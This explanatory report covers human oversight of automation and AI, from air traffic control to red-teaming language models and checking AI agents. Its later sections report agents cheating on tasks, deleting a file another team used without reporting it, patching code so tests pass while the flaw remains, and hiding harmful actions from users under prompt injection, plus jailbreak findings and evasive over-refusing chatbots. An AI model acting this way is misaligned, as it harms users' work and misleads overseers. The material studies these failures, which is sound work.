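If controllers miss conflicts because they trust an aid too much, seeing it fail during training might help them. The best-known test of this idea comes from outside aviation. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could. Later, after a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one.

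To measure complacency, the researchers identified the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis of each fault and recorded how many of them each person opened. People who had experienced failures checked significantly more of these readings than those who had only heard a warning. This is encouraging for course designers because the intervention takes little time and the measure was behavior rather than self-reported trust in the aid.

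However, even the people with this training didn't check everything they needed to. Most participants in both groups avoided the wrong repair, so there were too few errors to show whether the training prevented any. In a related experiment by Bahner and colleagues, after the aid had failed to raise an alarm, people watched more carefully for missed alarms but were not much better at checking its diagnoses, which suggests that the benefit is narrow.

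Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch (2012) also found that some people followed the aid's wrong advice even after opening all the readings they needed, which contradicted it. They had either explained away the contradiction or looked at the numbers without taking them in. More checking doesn't help these people, so a course would also have to teach them to decide what a reading should be before they open it, or a display would have to highlight the contradiction.

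Failures also affected people's behaviour more strongly than correct advice did. A few failures in training can therefore have a large effect, but they could also lead to automation neglect if they are much more common in training than at work. It is unknown how long the effect lasts. Participants in these simulations worked with the aid for hours, whereas a controller may use the same software for ten years without seeing it miss a conflict. Tower simulators could stage such a failure every few months.

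### Überlingen: two sources of orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert was working, tried repeatedly to call him but couldn't get through.

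The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL pilots followed TCAS, while the Russian pilots followed the controller, who could not see what TCAS had commanded. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS gives coordinated commands, so it protects an aircraft only if neither crew does the opposite. German investigators found that the international rules on responding to TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Russian aircraft's manual treated air traffic control as the main means of avoiding a collision. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines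 jets in January 2001, when one crew obeyed a controller's order to descend while TCAS was commanding a climb.

In late 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller says otherwise. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot has reported such a command. This is an example of routing, because the decision passes to the machine for the last half-minute, when the controller has older information and can speak to only one crew at a time. Airlines then had to train pilots to follow the rule under stress.

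The software took much longer to fix. TCAS could already reverse a command if the other aircraft did the wrong thing, but the logic didn't work when two aircraft descended together at almost the same height, as they did at Überlingen. Version 7.1 corrected this. The European Union required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident. Airbus also developed an autopilot that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, so the pilot doesn't have to choose.

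The new rule was the best value of these changes because it cost little and applied to every aircraft with TCAS. But it works only if pilots obey it, and the new software protects people when one of them doesn't. None of these changes would have helped the controller, who needed a second person in the room, a working telephone and a working alert.

### Testing AI agents as trainee controllers

Project Bluebird is developing AI agents that can direct aircraft. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the main British air traffic control company. To test the agents, Carvell and colleagues adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainees. The agents work in a digital twin, a simulation of the airspace that reproduces how aircraft respond to instructions. They can practise on about 30 exercises but, like human trainees, don't see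 the final exercises in advance.

For the assessment, each agent controls traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watches and writes a report. A certified assessor then marks each skill as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The researchers left out radio communication and what instructors call human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
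|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk follows rules that the researchers derived from expert interviews, while Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths. An article from CANSO, the industry body for air traffic control providers, reports that the team blamed one agent's failure on a lack of processing power rather than on its method. Hawk improved after its developers used the instructors' comments to make it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

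Neither agent ever let two aircraft come too close, but the assessor marked Hawk down for one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation, or about one lapse every 13 minutes. On those occasions, a change in the wind or a pilot's slow reaction might have brought the aircraft too close. An organisation that measures an AI's error rate only by bad outcomes will miss this kind of error, and it takes a trained person to recognise it.

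The instructors agreed with each other fairly well. In a separate check, at least seven of them independently marked each of 19 exercises, some done by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, and they were as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees.

The next step is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live data about real flights but sends its instructions only to their digital copies. Karp and Iannotta, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe a plan to do this in 2026 and compare the agent with the controllers on duty. Data can flow only out of the control room, so the agent can't affect real traffic. A good result would not be enough to justify live use, which *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) says would need substantial technical validation and regulatory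 work. The paper suggests that benefits would come sooner from uses other than directly controlling aircraft.

One such benefit has already come in recruitment. In autumn 2025 NATS used the digital twin to assess applicants for controller training. Applicants had to manage realistic traffic while recruiters observed their planning and communication. This is closer to the job than a test of memory or spatial reasoning. NATS won't know how well the assessment predicts success until those recruits have trained at the college and started work (NATS, 2026).

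### AI in control rooms today

In the United States, the FAA's main AI system is SMART, a planning tool that is part of an $875 million programme, according to *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). SMART combines 200 streams of data on schedules, weather and capacity, and recommends routes and departure times to avoid congestion. By November 2026, after members of Congress had asked for a pause in the Washington area, the FAA had extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (Pope, 2026).

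The FAA's *SMART One Pager* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A bad recommendation from SMART is therefore more likely to cause delays than a collision, although a plan that sends too many aircraft through one sector would leave that sector's controller less time to catch other problems. At the assumed $300,000 each, $875 million would pay for about 2,900 certified controllers. But SMART and additional controllers serve different purposes, and the academy couldn't train that many more people quickly at any price.

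In Europe, the system closest to automating controllers' decisions is ARGOS, a prototype from the intergovernmental air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. Carvell and colleagues reported in January 2026 that ARGOS was not yet in operation and used hand-written rules of thumb rather than modern AI.

### Why accident records can't settle the question

Aviation keeps unusually good records, but serious collisions are too rare to show whether training controllers or automating their warnings worked. Suppose a type of accident happens once every ten years on average, and a reform halves the risk. The chance of ten years without an accident rises from 37% to 61%, so a decade with no accidents would be only weak evidence that the reform had helped.

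Near misses are more common than collisions, so researchers can learn from them faster. But a new surveillance system may record incidents that nobody would have reported before, so the number of recorded near misses can rise even as flying gets safer.

The effect of controller shortages on safety is hard to measure. When a facility is short of controllers, the FAA either reduces traffic or orders overtime, which cost it $259 million in 2025. The shortage then appears in the records as delays and tired staff, and only occasionally as danger. The facilities with the worst shortages also tend to have the most complicated airspace, so simply comparing facilities would attribute to understaffing risks that come partly from the traffic.

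The size of the controller shortage is unclear. Claims Journal put it at about 3,500 certified controllers in April 2026. The FAA's plan implies a gap of about 1,600, with a new target of 12,563 and roughly 11,000 certified controllers at work. Much of the difference comes from a new assumption about how many hours each controller is available. Under the old assumption, the target would have been around 14,400.

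The FAA is hiring more trainees than in any year since 2008 while also installing equipment that shows tower controllers the position of aircraft and vehicles on the ground, even in poor weather. FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that 100 of 220 airports had the equipment by September. If runway incidents fall nationally, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the new staff and how much to the new equipment. Comparing airports that already have the equipment with similar ones still waiting for it could help separate the two effects. The comparison would be fair only if the FAA didn't start with the most dangerous airports, and if new controllers arrived at both groups at the same rate.

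## Red-teaming programmes: who finds the faults and what gets fixed

Red-teaming means attacking or probing a system to find out how it fails, so its developers can fix it. The practice came to AI from computer security. Developers do it before they release a model, and some continue afterwards through public competitions and bounties, which pay people for the failures they find.

Red-teamers are overseers whose work improves the model. A radiologist who catches an AI's mistake corrects it for one patient. If a red-teamer finds a fault that affects one case in 10,000 and the developer repairs it, a system that handles ten million cases a year makes 1,000 fewer errors annually. In the residual-harm formula, red-teaming lowers the model error rate but does not change the catch rate. Spending on people and spending on the model are therefore not entirely separate options here, because the developer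 has to pay for both the search and the repair.

### How testers' choices made a chatbot safer

In an early example from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to chatbots and try to get harmful replies (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). At each turn the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score how harmless a reply was.

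The researchers then built two kinds of safer chatbot. One wrote 16 replies each time and showed only the least harmful. It was the hardest to attack, but often because it was evasive, which makes a chatbot less useful to people with harmless questions. The other learned by trial and error to write replies that scored well. It became harder to attack as they made the model larger, which did not happen with chatbots that had no training on the testers' choices.

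### What a find costs

Two later competitions tested AI agents, which can use tools and take actions as well as talk. Both ran on the security company Gray Swan's platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which people tried to make 22 models break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with 13 models. For an attack to succeed in that contest, the agent usually had to do something harmful without revealing it to the user.

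| | Crowdworkers (2022) | First competition (2025) | Second competition (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 324 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 38,961 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | about 13,600 | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | 3 | 29 | 31 |
| Pay or prizes | $58,000–$74,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Pay per success | $4.30–$5.40 | $2.80 | $4.60 |

The pay in the first column is estimated from the usual rate of $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. The success figures in that column are also less reliable than the rest, because the crowdworkers judged their own attempts and each attempt was a whole conversation.

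The competitions' prizes, a few dollars per success, paid for only part of the work. They averaged about $86 per participant in both competitions. If each attempt took one minute, participants in the second competition worked for about 4,500 hours and earned an average of $9 an hour. At that pace, a company that paid testers $60 an hour would spend $1 per attempt, or $31 per success. Against the most resistant model, where one attempt in 200 succeeded, each success would cost $200. Finding faults becomes more expensive as the model improves, much as an overseer has to do more reviews to catch each error when errors are rare.

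Many successful attacks can exploit the same fault. In the first competition, a single attack template worked in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three of Google's models, and a developer might be able to stop all of those attacks with one repair. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their count but kept variations of the same attack, and they found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Finding a new kind of fault could therefore cost many times as much as finding a successful attack.

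### A few experts or a varied crowd

A small share of testers makes most of the attempts. In the 2022 study, about 50 people made 80% of them, around 620 each, while everyone else made fewer than 30 each. These are counts of attempts rather than faults found, but the researchers also estimated each tester's skill and found that some were much more effective than others. Dziemian and colleagues similarly report that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

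This is an argument for selecting red-teamers, and an open competition is a cheap way to do it. A company can pay modest prizes to hundreds of people and hire those who succeed against its strongest models. Success against strong models matters because, in the first competition, attacks that worked on them tended to work on weaker models too.

There is less evidence about training, and none of the three programmes tested a course for testers. In the second competition, the number of successes rose linearly with the number of attempts, so the participants' success rate as a group did not rise with practice. They may have improved while the easy faults ran out, or they may have kept reusing methods that already worked.

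If a company selects only the top scorers, they may all search in the same places. Suppose a model has 100 faults, an expert finds 40, and an average tester finds 25. Three experts with the same habits might find barely more than 40 between them. Three average testers whose searches are unrelated would find about 58, and three experts with unrelated searches about 78. A company should therefore choose a second tester who is likely to find the faults the first one misses.

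The 2022 crowdworkers left gaps of this kind. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse the chatbots' ability to write code, although the models' training data included some code. Their own staff, testing informally, found types of attack that worked but don't appear in the crowdworkers' data. Some crowdworkers asked for dangerous technical instructions, but the researchers weren't sure those testers knew enough to tell whether the answers would work.

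Even on ordinary topics, reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Their agreement reached at most 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A programme without experts may therefore struggle to recognise a serious find. But Ganguli's study had no comparison group of experts working under the same conditions, so it doesn't show how much more an expert finds per hour.

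Pay also affects the variety of attacks. Because the crowdworkers earned a fixed amount for each set of conversations, some reused a template and changed only a word or two. The first competition also had prizes for speed and for being the first to break a model, which give people a reason to try something new. A bonus for finds that lead to a repair would match the developer's aims even more closely.

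### Expert hours as a measure of the model

If red-teaming and repair are working, the next tester should need longer to find a fault. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, has measured how long its experts take to find a general weakness, meaning a way round the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. Finding and applying a general weakness for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier system and over seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

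This is unusually direct evidence of what improving the AI system achieved. Most studies of overseers measure how many errors get through, which depends on the cases and on the people checking them. Here the testers were experts, the type of harm was the same, and the attacks worked about equally well once found, but the work needed to find them changed. AISI attributes this to better safety training, additional monitoring of conversations, and more effort by companies to find and repair weaknesses quickly. A long attack also gives a company more chances to notice a suspicious user and ban them.

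The figure of 40 compares two different kinds of attack. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so its time excludes the work somebody else did to discover it, while the seven-hour attack required a new one. AISI doesn't name the systems, which may come from different companies, or say what the added protection cost, so nobody can calculate a return per dollar. Seven hours also isn't much for a determined attacker. At an assumed $100 an hour, the price of a general weakness rose from $17 to about $700. AISI has found a general weakness in every system it has tested.

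The improvement is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), an AISI researcher puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put much of their effort into the biological safeguards, and a monitor built for one subject may do nothing for the rest. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to compromise. Their users can switch off the monitors, and the developer can't fix a copy already on someone else's computer.

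Buying a more capable model does not replace this work. AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097). Its data come from the first Gray Swan competition, so the two reports are not independent evidence, but the result fits what Ganguli and colleagues saw in 2022. An organisation that rents its AI and waits for the next version may get a more capable system that is just as easy to attack. It would do better to ask the vendor how many hours experts spent on the latest test, and on which kinds of harm.

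### What people find that software doesn't

Software can do some of the searching by writing thousands of variations on an attack, sending them to the model and scoring the replies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team adopted such a tool because it had too many products to test by hand. Repeating an attack also shows how often the model fails, which matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

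The Microsoft team still relied on people for several kinds of find:

- Specialist content. AI judges could recognise hate speech, but were less reliable on medicine or computer security, so the team asked experts.
- Emotional effects. Testers played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves, and considered how a real person might take the replies.
- Language and culture. A reply that is harmless in one country may be offensive or dangerous in another.
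- Faults outside the model. In one video-processing product, the weak point was an outdated piece of ordinary software. The developers updated it and cut it off from the internal network.
- New kinds of harm. Testers connected a model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish, which no existing test measured.

Microsoft's account does not compare the success rates or costs of people and software on the same task, and AI judges have improved since it was published in January 2025. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues planned to make such a comparison and described manual testing as expensive and possibly slow.

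Hacking contests on ordinary software offer a rough comparison. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues report that their automated agent solved 41 of 45 challenges and won a contest with 155 teams. They also cut the cost of running it from $5,940 to $119 per billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. At $60 an hour, $119 would pay a human tester for about two hours. But a contest challenge has a definite answer, so the agent learns at once whether it has succeeded. Automated search is weaker without that signal, as when it looks for bad replies to grieving users.

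Some of the best value comes from using software to rerun attacks that people have found. The organisers of the first competition selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. A developer can rerun a collection like this after every update for very little money. The collection becomes less useful as developers train against it and attackers invent new methods, so Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions every quarter.

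### The queue behind the finders

Feffer and Sinha (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A programme that reports the faults it finds but not whether they were fixed invites that criticism. The clearest figures on fixes come from flaws in ordinary software, which are only an analogy for faults in AI models.

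In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search for security flaws in other people's software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the finds in open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers decide what to change. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck. By November, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. A further 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The ledger covered only 7,349 of the 37,966 finds that Anthropic claimed.

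The figure of 217 is too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, including those where they never answered the report. It adds that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and so has an interest in the subject. But 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported.

The trend is more worrying than the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 11,813 finds between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The dashboard's broader count of fixes rose by 208 from its September level of 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), or one fix for every 57 finds. At this pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear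 the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of those reports are recent, so the pace may pick up.

The first delay comes before maintainers hear of a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had over 29,000 possible flaws in October, of which its staff had checked only about 6,000. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, which leaves the checking to the people who also do the repairs.

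The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and published his assessment of 34. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones, and he had not yet decided on the other nine. Anthropic's stated accuracy of 94.2% covers only the findings that outside security firms had checked, and it counts duplicates as correct.

Delays also waste some of the work of finding flaws. The number of duplicate findings rose from two in September to well over 1,600 in November, and Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already repaired before Anthropic reported them. Unrepaired flaws can also add to the danger if they become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws, which will put more pressure on maintainers.

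Faults get fixed faster when the people who find them and the people who fix them work for the same organisation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes repairs to Anthropic's own systems. AI developers are mostly in this position, since they control the models their red teams attack. At Microsoft, the red team finds the risks and the product teams have the staff to deal with them. But a company can still find faults faster than it fixes them if it hires testers faster than it hires people to act on their reports.

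AI may eventually ease the shortage of people who can fix flaws. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) reports a 2026 test in which two leading models tried to repair six serious software flaws. The models seldom closed every route to a flaw without changing how the program behaved, and some repairs passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but for now a skilled engineer needs to check such repairs.

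### What another finder is worth

The rule for staffing follows from a simple limit:

faults repaired = the smaller of (real, distinct faults found) and (hours left for repair ÷ hours per repair)

Another finder reduces harm as long as engineers can repair faults faster than finders report them. After that, the extra reports join a queue and reduce harm very little. Engineers also have to check the reports, which leaves them less time for repairs. Suppose they have 100 hours a month, checking a report takes two hours, a repair takes eight, and 90% of reports describe a real and distinct fault.

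| Reports a month | Hours spent checking | Hours left for repair | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 9 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 2.5 |

Doubling the number of finders helps if the existing finders produce five reports a month, but does harm if they already produce ten. The engineers can avoid the harm by ignoring reports after the eleventh each month, but then the extra finders add nothing. If only a quarter of reports are real, which is close to the share among those curl's maintainer had settled, the engineers can repair at most about six faults a month, down from nearly ten.

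At that point the money should go to more engineers, or to people who check reports before the engineers see them. KIberblick runs its own small search for software flaws, and it rechecks each find and demonstrates that the flaw is real before telling a maintainer. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 finds. Its projects may have been easier to deal with than Anthropic's, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large.

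Finding more faults still has some value when engineers can't repair them all, because they can repair the worst ones first. This works only if someone can rank the faults. In Garrity's September figures, Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of faults as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same faults. When nearly every fault is rated high or critical, a longer list doesn't help engineers much in choosing which to repair first.

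Unlike software flaws, many successful attacks on an AI model share a cause, so a developer may be able to block hundreds of them by retraining the model once or adding one monitor. Testers who work out what the attacks have in common help each repair block more of them. Testers are also useful after a repair, because a change that blocks one attack may leave a close variant working or create a new problem. Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and in each round the testers checked the developers' work and looked for new faults.

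## People supervising language models and agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, editing files or issuing refunds. The record of its work can run to dozens of pages, with one wrong step somewhere in the middle. The agent may know more about the subject than its overseer. It also acts while the overseer is watching, so it may delete a file before anyone objects.

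*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the overseer is often also the user, who wants to get the job done. Agents that keep asking for permission wear people down until they approve requests without paying much attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the tests.

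### Researching an answer and becoming surer of it

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can check an AI's answers on subjects they don't know. The researchers gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 chose the right one 75% of the time. The researchers told participants only that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

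Participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half also received six questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer.

The extra questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each participant did about 16 hours of research in total and ended up no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

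After doing research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. But a person who doesn't know the law of evidence may not recognise a contradiction, so failing to find one is little reason to trust the answer. Specialists who reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

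In a smaller experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with a chatbot. They were right 69% of the time, while the chatbot alone was right 75%. People who first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that these arguments improved accuracy when the chatbot was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Opposing arguments did not help Google's factuality raters either.

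In 2022 Bowman and colleagues had found more encouraging results: people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the model told them. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the evidence is only suggestive. If their explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models improve, because people will know more than the model on fewer questions.

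These experiments used non-experts, old models and simple kinds of help. A lawyer checking the contract questions would probably have done much better.

### Help that works when the AI is right

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long documents and spotting deception. More than 420 members of the public answered them, and so did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

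The AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time, excluding one test that was too easy for the AI. Sending people the questions on which the AI was less confident raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have been about 78% accurate. Routing by confidence found very few of these questions, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting which answers were correct. Routing worked better in the fact-checking experiments, where the AI and the people were closer in accuracy.

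Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for 122 questions about which the AI was especially unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On those the AI had got wrong, it rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from people accepting correct answers. Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

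In another form of help, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered only those it was unsure about. This helped with questions about long texts but not with spotting deception. The AI's smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Overseers who work through a checklist written by the AI may likewise never consider the most important question.

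### Checking an agent that uses a computer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. The agent displays its plan, a description of every action and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

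In the first study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the record of the agent's work too long and repetitive to review.

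The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as reading the wrong price.

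The researchers then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant actions and screenshots. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with the standard interface and four with the new one, half of them wrong. Readers can work out the counts in the first two rows from the averages in the paper.

| | Standard interface | New interface |
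|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate was 54% with both interfaces. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new one, but only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers. They also found errors about 15% faster, though with so few people this could be chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is a little more certain.

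The green ticks in the display may explain some of that confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A tool that presents the agent's claims more clearly can save time, but to help people catch more errors, it probably has to check those claims against something other than the agent's account.

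### Learning to oversee instead of redoing the work

People who are experts in a task may still not know how to oversee an AI doing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of grading student tests had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and realised they couldn't finish in time.

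After discussion, they suggested better approaches. One was to look first at unusual answers and at those with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse. Another was to start with students who had narrowly failed, for whom a mistake would matter most. Two groups also suggested checking whatever was easiest, which would save time but might miss the serious errors. The study did not measure how many errors people found with any of these methods.

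It does suggest a course for overseers should teach them how to choose what to check. They should also check a random sample, because checking only suspicious cases doesn't show how many errors are in the rest. The other experiments suggest further lessons. Recchia's participants needed to ask what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong, and Microsoft's needed to check what the agent had assumed and whether it had carried out each step correctly. None of these studies tested a course, so nobody knows how much such lessons would raise the catch rate.

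A course would need practice cases in which the trainer knows what the agent did wrong. Recorded runs from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) could supply them. The benchmark plants opportunities to cheat in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. It was designed to measure how often models cheat without relying on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable.

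### Choosing a model that cheats less

An organisation may be able to avoid many errors by switching models. In December 2026 Gray Swan, whose platform hosted the red-teaming competitions, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

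The table shows results for seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The last column assumes that overseers catch 54% of the cheating, the share of wrong answers that Microsoft's participants caught.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Missed per 1,000 tasks |
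|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 86 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | 234 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 289 |

The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company using Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to raise its overseers' catch rate from 54% to 99.4% to get the same result as switching to GPT-6.2 Astra. No course in any of the other fields has come close to that. Even a company using Claude Fable 5.2 would need a catch rate of about 91% to match the switch.

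Small differences at the top of the table matter less than they seem to, because each score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. A company whose work doesn't resemble that scenario might see no difference between Claude and GPT.

Cheating is also just one kind of error. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. It classifies 6% as cheating of this kind, 17% as destructive actions and 43% as overeagerness. The reports are unverified, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures. But a company that chose its model using only the cheating test could overlook the errors its users mind most.

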